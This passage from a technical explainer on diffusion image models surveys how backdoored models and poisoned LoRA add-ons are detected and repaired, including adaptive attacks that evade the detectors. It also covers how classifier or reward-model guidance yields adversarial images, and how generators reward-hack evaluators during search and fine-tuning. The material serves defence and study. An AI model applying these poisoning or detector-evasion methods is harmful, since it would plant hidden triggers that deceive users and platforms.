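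However, both of those attacks replace the entire picture. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences for diffusion models, found the similar attention maps in VillanDiffusion, which produces one fixed image, but not in EvilEdit, which swaps one object for another. According to GPT-4o, pictures made with EvilEdit kept 85% of the other details in the prompt, while those from the whole-prompt version of the Rickrolling text-encoder attack kept only 5.5%. An attack that leaves most of the picture unchanged also leaves most of the attention maps unchanged, so T2IShield would probably miss a small logo or web address from PoisonLoRA.

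Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look at the noise predictions instead. Their detector, TNC-Detect, calculates how much the prediction changes from one step to the next:

TNCₜ = mean squared difference between ε̂ₜ and ε̂ₜ₋₁

On ordinary prompts, this value follows a steady pattern. A trigger diverts the image towards the attacker's target and makes the value spike. The detector learns the usual mean and spread at each step from 500 clean prompts, then flags any prompt whose value rises too far above that range. An outside auditor needs only a log of the noise predictions, not the model's weights.

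The next table compares detection accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where guessing would score about 50%. NaviT2I, another detector, masks words in the prompt and checks for changes in the denoiser's neurons at the first step. The BadT2I attack poisons pairs of captions and images. DreamBooth teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs, and attackers can misuse it. Each T2IShield figure is the better result from its two versions.

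| Attack | T2IShield | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 51.6% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 51.1% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 51.0% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 72.4% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| DreamBooth backdoor | 59.1% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

T2IShield's accuracy is close to chance on most of these attacks, despite its high score in the original paper. TNC-Detect does better but still misclassifies about a quarter of the EvilEdit and DreamBooth prompts. It was less accurate on Stable Diffusion XL, averaging 78.5% over four attacks. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which uses flow matching, Wang, Gu and colleagues tested only BadT2I. They had to switch to measuring changes in the image itself, and accuracy was 76.7% and 85.4% for the two kinds of trigger, compared with about 51% on both for NaviT2I.

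An adaptive attack that trained the backdoor to keep successive noise predictions close together made detection harder, but it also made the pictures much worse, with or without the trigger. Detection also became unreliable when the user's classifier-free guidance weight differed from the one used for the clean baseline, and it recovered only with a baseline calculated at the same weight. Add-ons could cause the same problem, because even a harmless LoRA or ControlNet changes the noise predictions. An auditor might therefore need a new baseline for each combination of modules.

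None of the attacks in these three papers involves a ControlNet. Methods that split the prompt or mask its words cannot isolate a trigger in the layout image. TNC-Detect might find one, since it uses only the noise predictions, but this needs testing.

### Checking the file before using it

These detectors flag prompts, so they find a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. A platform would prefer to reject the file when someone uploads it. An add-on is easier to examine this way than a main model, because the auditor can compare the same generator's output with and without it.

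Lyu and colleagues suggest measuring the similarity between pairs of phrases such as "car" and "red car", first in the base model and then with the LoRA. A harmless LoRA should shift these similarities only slightly, whereas their backdoored one made the similarity collapse at the trigger word. They demonstrate the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but give no false-positive rate. The method also requires the auditor's list of phrases to include the trigger adjective.

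Chen and colleagues tried searching automatically for prompts that make a LoRA's pictures unusually repetitive and very different from the base model's. After 200 rounds, the search had not found the real triggers, but it had found three unrelated words that made the phishing LoRA draw fragments of text, which would give an auditor good reason to be suspicious. The search took more than 24 hours on one high-end GPU. At one day per LoRA, checking every LoRA trained on Civitai in a month would require about 29,000 such GPUs.

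They also tested PEFTGuard, which classifies a LoRA from its weights without generating images. After training on 200 clean and 200 poisoned LoRAs, its best version caught all 50 poisoned LoRAs in the test but also flagged 16 of the 50 clean ones. When the hidden content was of a kind not in its training data, it again caught all 50 but flagged 22 clean ones. Chen and colleagues infer that an attacker could evade the detector by choosing new content, but its only errors in these tests were false alarms. If one upload in 1,000 were poisoned, even the lower false-alarm rate would mean about 320 false alarms for each poisoned LoRA caught. An attack built by a different method might still get past it.

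A user who finds a backdoor in a separate add-on can delete the file, but if a LoRA is already fused into the main model, the model's weights need repair. Wang, Gu and colleagues developed a repair method that starts from one suspicious prompt and generates 100 variations of it. A second generator without the backdoor produces clean pictures for these prompts, and the method retrains the damaged model on these pictures at the steps where the anomalies appeared. Across four attacks on main models, the average attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%, with little change in ordinary image quality. The retraining took about three minutes.

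### Signatures and records of origin

A digital signature lets a user confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. This would help against impersonators and tampered downloads, but it would not stop MasqLoRA or PoisonLoRA, because the attacker is the publisher and can sign the poisoned file. A developer who unknowingly trained a ControlNet on poisoned data would also sign the model.

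A record of how each module was made would be more useful once someone has found a poisoned one. Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms track which LoRAs went into each remix, so that they could identify and withdraw everything made from a poisoned LoRA. Lapid and Dubin want similar records of the data used to train ControlNets. Neither team tested such a system. It would depend on uploaders to report their sources truthfully, and most of the image LoRAs in the survey described earlier had no detailed training record. Platforms could avoid this problem for LoRAs trained or merged on their own servers by writing the record themselves.

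## Why can guidance satisfy a classifier without producing the right picture?

The attacks described so far begin with someone altering a prompt, an image or a file. Classifier guidance can produce the wrong picture without any tampering, because it follows the same gradient that an attacker would use. Sampling can therefore end with an image that the classifier confidently labels "goldfinch" but that shows no goldfinch. Guidance by reward models or safety functions can fail in the same way (with reward models, researchers call this reward hacking), but classifiers are the simplest case.

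### Early suspicions about CLIP guidance

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared two ways of making an early text-to-image model follow a caption. One was classifier-free guidance. The other was CLIP guidance, which uses CLIP in place of a classifier and moves the noisy image along the gradient

∇ [f(xₜ) · g(c)]

Here f(xₜ) is CLIP's embedding of the noisy image and g(c) is its embedding of the caption. Their dot product is large when the image matches the caption.

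CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance. The team suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model that calculated the score, so they asked people to compare the images. They collected 1,000 comparisons for each of two questions and converted the answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

| Guidance | Realism | Match to caption |
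|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By the Elo formula, people would prefer the classifier-free image to the CLIP-guided one about 71% of the time for realism and 62% of the time for matching the caption, counting ties as half. They would prefer the CLIP-guided image to the unguided one 69% of the time for matching the caption, so CLIP's gradient was partly useful. The ratings show that the CLIP score was misleading, but they don't measure how much of the error came from adversarial patterns.

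The CLIP model that supplied the gradient had been trained on noisy images, which should have made it a better guide than an off-the-shelf one. A separate, public model calculated the score, but the two were trained partly on the same data. Judging images with a second model may therefore not be enough to reveal the problem.

Ho and Salimans worried that classifier guidance might have improved FID and Inception scores simply by fooling classifiers, since both measures depend on an image classifier. Classifier-free guidance achieved a similar trade-off between the two measures without using a classifier's gradient, which suggests that the gains do not depend on attacking a classifier.

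"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" also argues that its method, which follows the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt, is not a hidden attack on an implicit classifier. Such an attack would follow the gradient of the classifier's score, and the increases and decreases given by a gradient must cancel along any path that returns to its starting point. The outputs of an ordinary neural network don't have to meet this condition, so in general there is no classifier whose gradient the updates follow.

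### An accurate classifier can have a useless gradient

A classifier is trained to output the right probabilities, but guidance uses the slope of the log probability. Suppose a classifier's log probability is correct except for a tiny ripple, 0.001 × sin(100,000x). The error never exceeds 0.001, so accuracy hardly changes. But the ripple's slope reaches 100, which could easily overwhelm the true slope.

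*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) proves this by constructing a series of classifiers whose prediction error shrinks to zero while the error in their guidance grows without limit. The classifiers are made by adding high-frequency ripples to the true label probabilities.

They also prove a limit on the guidance error for classifiers that meet certain smoothness conditions. If the average KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) between the true and predicted label probabilities is ε², the mean squared error of the guidance is at most about dε, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of values in the image. Halving this limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. They recommend choosing guidance classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy.

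In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two small classifiers to predict whether celebrity photographs were labelled "female", one on clean photographs and the other on noisy ones. When they added noise over 400 steps, the one trained on clean photographs was guessing at random before step 100. Generation runs through those steps in reverse, so this classifier would be guessing for more than three quarters of the sampling loop if it received the noisy image directly.

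Giving the classifier the denoised estimate restored its accuracy. To check the gradients as well, the team calculated

‖gradient at xₜ − gradient at xₜ₋₁‖ / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

A high value means that the guidance changes direction sharply between neighbouring steps. Using the denoised estimate lowered this value substantially, but it was still higher than the noise-trained classifier's. So high accuracy on the denoised estimates was not enough to give steady guidance.

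Replacing each gradient with a moving average of recent ones closed much of the remaining gap. An average changes slowly by construction, so its stability does not show that it points the right way. *GradCheck* (2024), an earlier study, gives more direct support by finding that stabilising the gradients of classifiers trained without noise significantly improved the images they helped to generate.

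### A low loss and the wrong picture

Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs, to steer an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". They recorded the classifier's loss at every step and, for comparison, its loss on 100 real photographs of the bird. They show one run that succeeded and one that failed. The loss fell to a low level in both, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the failure.

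*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) suggests why such failures often look like good pictures of something else. The denoiser pulls the image towards natural pictures, while the gradient pulls it towards the nearest region that the classifier assigns to the requested class. Adversarial examples often lie imperceptibly close to natural images, so adding a faint pattern to a picture of a sparrow may satisfy the classifier with much less change than turning the sparrow into an indigo bird.

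Shen and colleagues also examined the gradients without a diffusion model, starting from a random background and taking 1,000 steps along each classifier's gradient towards "cock" or "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier produced something that resembled the bird, while ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. A classifier trained to resist adversarial examples gave the most vivid result.

### Why training on noise helps

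A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. A smaller constant means a smoother function. A network's loss ℓ may have no useful limit of this kind, but averaging it over random noise creates one. Define

ℓ̂(x) = average of ℓ(x + σε) over random noise ε

where σ is the strength of the noise. Shen and colleagues prove that if ℓ lies between 0 and C, then ℓ̂ is Lipschitz with constant

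C · √(2 / (πσ²))

The proof differentiates the bell curve of the noise instead of the loss, so it works even where the loss jumps. In any direction u of length 1, the slope of ℓ̂ is the average of ℓ(x + σε) · (u · ε) / σ. The loss is at most C, and u · ε is a standard normal random number whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so the slope is at most about 0.8C/σ.

With C = 1, the limit is about 0.8 when σ is 1, 1.6 when σ is 0.5, and 8.0 when σ is 0.1, so it loosens as the noise fades towards the end of the sampling loop.

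Even the tightest of these limits does not rule out adversarial examples, because it depends on the distance across all the pixels together. Changing each of the 786,432 values in a 512-by-512 colour image by 0.0014, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a total distance of about 1.24 (0.0014 × √786,432). When σ is 1, the limit allows this move to change the loss by about 1, its whole range, even though each value changes by less than half of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The theorem also describes an exact average over noise, which a classifier trained on noisy images only approximates.

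### Averaging over altered copies

A developer who wants to keep an off-the-shelf classifier could add noise to many copies of the denoised estimate and average the gradients. Images have so many dimensions that this would take an impractical number of copies. Shen and colleagues instead shift, resize, recolour or cut pieces out of the estimate at random. If A is one of these alterations, the guidance becomes

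g = average over A of ∇ℓ(f(A(x̂₀)), y)

A picture of a goldfinch still shows a goldfinch after a small shift, whereas an adversarial pattern often depends on the exact position of its pixels. Averaging the classifier's gradients over altered copies of the image therefore tends to reinforce the changes that help draw the bird and cancel out the others. With ten alterations, the target's colour and shape began to appear in ResNet-50's accumulated gradient.

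The method adds this averaging and a step size that adapts to the gradient to FreeDoM, an earlier training-free method. The table shows results for a face-generation model. "Distance" measures how far the images were from the requested condition. Lower is better for both measures.

| Condition | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, improved | FID, FreeDoM | FID, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of facial regions | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
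| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

FID improved along with the distance, which is encouraging because an adversarial pattern could lower the distance without improving FID. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the averaging from the effect of the step size.

In another test with an ImageNet model and text prompts, the CLIP score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. The researchers guided the images with one CLIP model and scored them with a larger one to avoid rewarding adversarial images. The GLIDE experiment suggests that this precaution may only partly work.

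Averaging over ten altered copies increased the time per step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the classifier is much smaller than the denoiser. However, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial gradients cannot be completely eliminated without further training.

### Training the classifier against attacks

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, trained a classifier specifically for guidance. They added noise to training images, made a small change to each noisy image to fool the current classifier, and trained the classifier to give the altered image its correct label. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, because full-strength attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier early in training.

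Adversarial training constrains the classifier's gradient in a way that ordinary training does not. The attack used in training follows that gradient, so the training loss rises if a small step along it leads to a wrong label.

They tested the classifier on an older ImageNet model that generates 128-by-128-pixel images and compared it with the ordinary noise-trained classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol used.

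| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

The new classifier improved precision and slightly improved FID, but reduced the variety of the images. Since an attack on a classifier could also improve FID, the researchers showed people 200 pairs of images and asked which image was more realistic and closer to the description. Among people who chose a side, the majority preferred the new classifier's image in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. Individual answers were more evenly split, with 40.4% favoring the new classifier, 32.4% favoring the ordinary one, and the rest seeing no difference.

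This is good evidence that quality improved modestly, but weaker evidence that adversarial training prevents failures like the indigo bird. The generator in this experiment already received the class label, so it could produce the right image without a classifier.

The method may also suit flow matching, which current generators use. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to distinguish partly generated images from intermediate states computed backwards from real images. They then correct the generated images by following the classifier's gradient, and use adversarial training to keep that gradient stable. The corrections improved FID, but only in tests on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier also estimates whether an image is on course to look real, not what it shows. None of these studies tested a large current generator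 such as FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image-2.1.

### When fooling the classifier is the goal

Some researchers use adversarial gradients deliberately, to make images that expose weaknesses in a classifier. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, ask a generator for one class, such as a mushroom, while steering it with the classifier's gradient for a different label yₐ:

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p(yₐ | xₜ₋₁)

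Here, s sets the strength of the attack, and σₜ depends on the noise level. The attack succeeds if a person still sees a mushroom and the classifier outputs yₐ.

If the target label yₐ is "goldfinch", AdvDiff produces a picture of a mushroom that the classifier labels as a goldfinch. A user who had asked for a goldfinch would consider that image a failure. If the guidance really turned the mushroom into a goldfinch, the user would be satisfied but the attack would have failed. Dai and colleagues point out that the attack success rate misses such failed attacks, because it checks only the classifier's label. A user who gets the wrong picture needs better guidance. AdvDiff only uses the generator as a tool, so the classifier it attacks needs to become more robust.

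Collins and colleagues found that AdvDiff's images differ very little from those the generator makes without the attack. Their method, NatADiff, is designed to fool classifiers other than the one that supplied the gradient. It exploits shortcuts that many classifiers learn independently. For example, a classifier that associates sharks with the sea may fail to recognise a shark lying on sand.

NatADiff steers the denoiser towards images that combine features of the true class and the wrong one. Like Shen and colleagues, it also averages over altered copies of the image to suppress faint pixel patterns. It fooled the original classifier about as often as the best existing attacks did, and its images fooled other classifiers significantly more often. Averaging alone did not produce such images. This suggests that averaging is a limited safeguard, since a classifier that relies on the sea to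 recognise a shark could still accept a picture with no shark in it, and shifting or recolouring the picture does not remove the sea.

### How far guidance can move the images

If guidance is weak enough, it cannot change the generator's output very much, whatever the classifier's flaws. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, make this precise for attacks like AdvDiff, and the mathematics also applies to well-meant guidance. They treat sampling as a continuous process and write the guidance at time t as an added push uₜ. Then

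KL(guided ‖ unguided) = ½ · average of ∫ ‖uₜ‖² dt

The left side measures how much the guidance changes the probabilities of entire paths from noise to image. The right side is the total energy of the pushes. Under further assumptions, this divergence also limits FID, measured between the guided and unguided images:

√FID ≤ K · √KL + a small error

where K is a constant. Halving every push cuts the energy to a quarter and halves the first term on the right. Because this is an upper limit, strong guidance does not have to ruin the images, but it can.

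Lee and colleagues also reduce the damage at a given strength. They split the classifier's gradient w into a part parallel to the denoiser's score s (the direction in which the image becomes more probable fastest) and a part perpendicular to it, and keep only the second:

u = w − [(w · s) / (s · s)] · s

The perpendicular part moves the image between roughly equally probable pictures. The removed part distorts the distribution by making the image more or less probable.

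The two versions were compared on an older latent diffusion model, which was conditioned on one class while guidance steered it towards another. ResNet-50 supplied the gradient and was also used to evaluate the result.

| Guidance strength | FID, full gradient | FID, perpendicular part | Success, full gradient | Success, perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.35 | 35.74 | 97.1% | 50.1% |
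| 1 | 34.98 | 34.58 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 34.66 | 33.90 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 39.90 | 35.09 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 69.37 | 44.89 | 100% | 99.6% |

The projection made little difference to FID at low strength but prevented much of the damage at high strength. Each setting used only 1,300 images, which is few for FID, although both versions started from the same random noise. The energy formula doesn't hold exactly for the tested program, because the program pushes the image after each denoising step and rescales the push to a fixed length.

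At strength 2, both versions had their best FID, and ResNet-50 assigned the wrong class to every image. Limiting how far guidance shifts the distribution can keep the pictures realistic, but even a very small shift may be enough for a classifier to accept the wrong picture.

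## What happens when images are optimised hard against a reward model?

*Reward hacking* occurs when an evaluator's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not improve. It can happen when a program generates many images and keeps the highest-scoring one, or when a developer fine-tunes the generator on the score.

### Why the best-scoring image disappoints

Suppose that an evaluator's score for an image is its true quality plus an unrelated error:

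score = quality + error

Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances add up, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 images is on average about 3.55.

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winning image's expected quality is only about 1.77. With a worse evaluator, whose errors had a variance of 9, the winner would score 7.93 but have an expected quality of 0.79.

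Selection still helps here, because a random image has an expected quality of 0. Selection does harm only if the evaluator badly overrates some poor images. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the evaluator score it above every ordinary image, although its true quality is −5.

| Images generated | Expected quality without the flaw | Chance that a flawed image wins | Expected quality with the flaw |
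|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −2.32 |

A longer search first improves the result slightly and then ruins it, while the score rises throughout.

### Verifier hacking in search

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this failure "verifier hacking" when it comes from a search. They started sampling from many different random noises and kept the images that a verifier scored highest. On ImageNet, using classifiers built on CLIP and another image network, DINO, as verifiers, they got more recognisable objects but less variety. Because the classifiers score each image separately and don't measure variety, a longer search produced only a few kinds of picture.

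The team also tested FLUX.1-dev, a predecessor of FLUX.2, on 200 prompts, choosing from 96 images for each. An ensemble ranked each prompt's images by CLIP score, by the reward model ImageReward, and by Aesthetic Score, which rates how attractive an image is and, unlike the CLIP score, ignores the prompt. It kept the image with the best average rank. Gemini 1.5 Flash then graded the chosen images out of 100.

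| Verifier used in the search | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching with either the Aesthetic Score or the CLIP score lowered the other, but only by 2% to 3%. Gemini's grade rose in every case. The drop was small because the search doesn't change the denoiser, so it can only choose images that the generator could have made anyway.

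The choice of verifier mattered more on a benchmark that checks whether images match the details of the prompt. The Aesthetic Score lowered the score for correct textures on this benchmark from 0.63 to 0.58. It also weakened the ensemble, which did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories.

Ma and colleagues tried to limit the hacking by searching only near the current best candidate. This preserved more variety on ImageNet, but on FLUX.1-dev it lowered both Gemini's grades and the verifiers' scores, so it offered no clear benefit.

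*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports the same trade-off in Infinity, an autoregressive generator. The most thorough search raised the Aesthetic Score from 6.06 to 7.75 but lowered the CLIP score from 0.71 to 0.67. On prompts that specify colours, shapes or positions, ImageReward and the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision were the hardest verifiers to exploit. The best score among independent images grew with the logarithm of their number, so each further gain needs many times more images. This limits how far simply picking the best image can exploit a verifier.

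### Optimising the starting noise

A program can avoid that limit by following the reward's gradient. In noise optimisation, it generates an image, calculates how to change the random noise to raise the reward, makes that change, and repeats.

Optimising images hard against a reward model can cause reward hacking, and *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from an existing method called DNO. When the prompt was for a fly and the reward was the Aesthetic Score, DNO produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. When the reward was darkness, it produced an almost black image without the white cat specified in the prompt.

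DNO already limits how far the noise can move. But the sampling loop is so nonlinear that a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. MIRA penalises changes in the images instead. If z₀ is the original noise and z the optimised noise, it minimises

−reward + β · KL(images from z ‖ images from z₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can calculate the KL divergence exactly for images, so MIRA replaces it with

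average of Σₜ σₜ² · (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²)

where s is the denoiser's score (the gradient of the log probability) and σₜ depends on the noise level. Unlike a true divergence, this substitute can be negative, so a low value doesn't prove that the images have stayed close to the originals. A separate measure of the distance from the original model's images gives better evidence: it was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO.

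In tests on two older models, people preferred MIRA's image to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 55.75% on Stable Diffusion XL. When the Aesthetic Score was the reward and each method had the same computing time, MIRA won 53.3% of comparisons against picking the best of 50 images, and 37.8% against DAS, a method that steers several candidates at once. So MIRA corrects much of the damage done by noise optimisation, but simply picking the best of many images may work almost as well.

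### Fine-tuning on the score

Fine-tuning changes the denoiser itself, so images of a kind that the original model almost never produced can become common. One method uses the reward's gradient to update the denoiser's weights. Reinforcement learning needs only the reward scores, not the reward's gradient. It generates a group of images for each prompt and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

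Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, report reward hacking in a current generator, FLUX.2-dev. They trained it on PickScore, a public reward model, and separately on their own reward model, which had learned from about 5 million human votes. In both cases the reward kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then fell, so even a very large set of human preferences was not enough to prevent hacking. The generator added unrequested garbled text and drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt requested a cartoon.

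*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares different rewards on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator. Developers use the same kinds of reward for diffusion models. Training on HPS, a model of human preferences, produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less well. Training on an object detector, or on a model that checks the image against the prompt, produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, with lower scores for beauty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes similar shortcuts in diffusion models trained on GenEval, a test that checks for requested objects. Their compositions became simpler and backgrounds disappeared.

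Structural artefacts appeared in the images with every reward that Hong and colleagues tried. Examples included bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove them, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one containing artefacts. HPS scored the clean picture higher 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The Aesthetic Score did so 42% of the time, so it tended to score the damaged picture higher. ImageReward was the best of the eight existing evaluators at 68%, counting ties as half.

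### Why combining rewards helps only partly

In the earlier example, averaging two evaluators with independent errors would raise the expected quality of the best of 100 images from 1.77 to 2.05, but it would stay at 1.77 if both made the same errors. Both evaluators can miss the same structural artefacts. Combining HPS with the object detector made training steadier, but neither reliably penalised a bent racket, and the artefacts remained.

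Rewards can also conflict. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on the CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, that score had risen by 7.27%, while the score from HP, a reward model for human preferences, had fallen by 4.38%. They argue that a weighted sum of rewards does not solve the problem.

First, prompts have different ceilings. A plain request may have a lower highest achievable score than an elaborate one, but the usual loss,

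constant − Σₖ wₖ · rewardₖ(image)

pushes every image towards the same target. Strictly speaking, the constant has no gradient, so the harm must come from the lack of a stopping point. Once an image is as good as its prompt allows, only an exploit can raise its score further.

Second, a weak evaluator remains easy to exploit even when its score is added to others. On two sets of human preferences, CLIP predicted people's choices correctly 60.3% of the time, while HP did so 88.5% of the time.

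The PG-OT method generates 50 images for each prompt in advance and uses as targets those that no other image beats on every reward. GPT-4o also inspects images during training, and if it detects early signs of reward hacking, the method drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier version of the model.

With PG-OT, 17.1% of images beat the original model's on all four rewards. Training on the best weighted sum of the rewards achieved 13.4%, slightly less than training on HP alone (13.7%), so adding weaker evaluators brought no gain on this measure. Human judges preferred PG-OT's images 80% of the time over those from the weighted sum and 61% of the time over those from HP alone.

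### Penalising known artefacts

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, supplies an evaluator for the missing property. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probabilities of the two answers:

reward = p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

An automatic procedure improves the wording of the question without changing the model's weights. It tests the wording on about 200 labelled images, examines the mistakes, proposes new wordings and keeps the best. With the final wording, the model chose the clean image in 80% of the 202 pairs.

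Training the larger Janus-Pro on HPS alone lowered its realism, as graded by GPT-4o, from 0.547 to 0.475. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.661, but the aesthetic grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582, partly because the colours were less exaggerated. Realism also improved with every other reward combination in the study.

ArtifactReward is itself a reward, however, so a generator can learn to exploit its mistakes too. Ban and colleagues use their detectors for garbled text and excessive photorealism as vetoes instead. Let z be an image's preference reward relative to the batch average, and let v be 1 if a detector finds a known exploit and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes

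z − v · max(z, 0)

An image loses any positive reward if a detector finds an exploit in it, but gets no extra reward for passing the check. Each detector runs only on prompts where it is relevant, so the photorealism detector doesn't run on requests for photographs. That detector checks whether a picture is too photorealistic by comparing it with the original model's picture for the same prompt.

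The full recipe raised FLUX.2-dev by 69 Elo points on the Arena leaderboard, where users compare images without knowing which model made them. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the new model's image to the original's about 60% of the time. Because the recipe also rewards images for containing what the prompt asks for, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the veto. Arena's users also supplied the votes behind the reward model, so part of the gain may reflect their tastes. An exploit that a detector misses keeps its full reward, so training still favours images that fool the detector.

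### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. Their method, RSA-FT, leaves the reward model r unchanged but replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward nearby:

flattened reward = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ≈ r(x − ρ · ∇r / ‖∇r‖)

An image can be scored after the small change that lowers its reward the most. Like averaging over altered copies, this removes the advantage of fragile patterns, while a real improvement should still score well. One step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest approximates this worst-case change. RSA-FT makes a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights, so the reward also has to stay high under small changes to the model.

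In one training run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, scores from two other evaluators were lower when the reward was sharper (correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). This does not prove that sharpness causes hacking, because both may increase as training continues. The results of using the flattened reward are more direct evidence. All the models in the table were trained on HPS.

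| Model and training method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

Training with AlignProp raised HPS but lowered PickScore, which is a mild case of reward hacking. RSA-FT reversed this, but it also raised HPS much more than direct training did, so some of the benefit may come from easier optimisation. The gains on Stable Diffusion 3 were small. HPS and PickScore both started from CLIP, so they may share flaws. The human study had only 17 raters.

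### Restraining only the suspicious images

The standard safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty, again with strength β, for diverging from the original model. If training reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, the relative frequency of a flawed image and a good one becomes

p(flawed) / p(good) = [p₀(flawed) / p₀(good)] · exp([r(flawed) − r(good)] / β)

where p₀ is the probability under the original model. Suppose the flawed image was originally 1,000 times rarer but scores 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, it remains about seven times rarer. With β = 0.05, it becomes 22 times more common than the good one.

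A strong penalty prevents hacking but also holds back real improvements. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that the penalty mainly delays hacking, since runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, they calculate w, the share of the other images in the batch that it beats, under the reward used for training and under two auxiliary evaluators, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward:

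suspicion = w(training reward) − average of w(auxiliary rewards)

An image that ranks near the top on the training reward but near the bottom on other rewards probably scores well because of a flaw in the training reward. GARDO penalises roughly the most suspicious 10% of images. It also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't pull the generator back to its starting point. Good images that differ from the rest of their group get extra reward.

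The next table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 600 training steps with a reward for drawing legible text. HPSv3 is a preference model that was not used in training.

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
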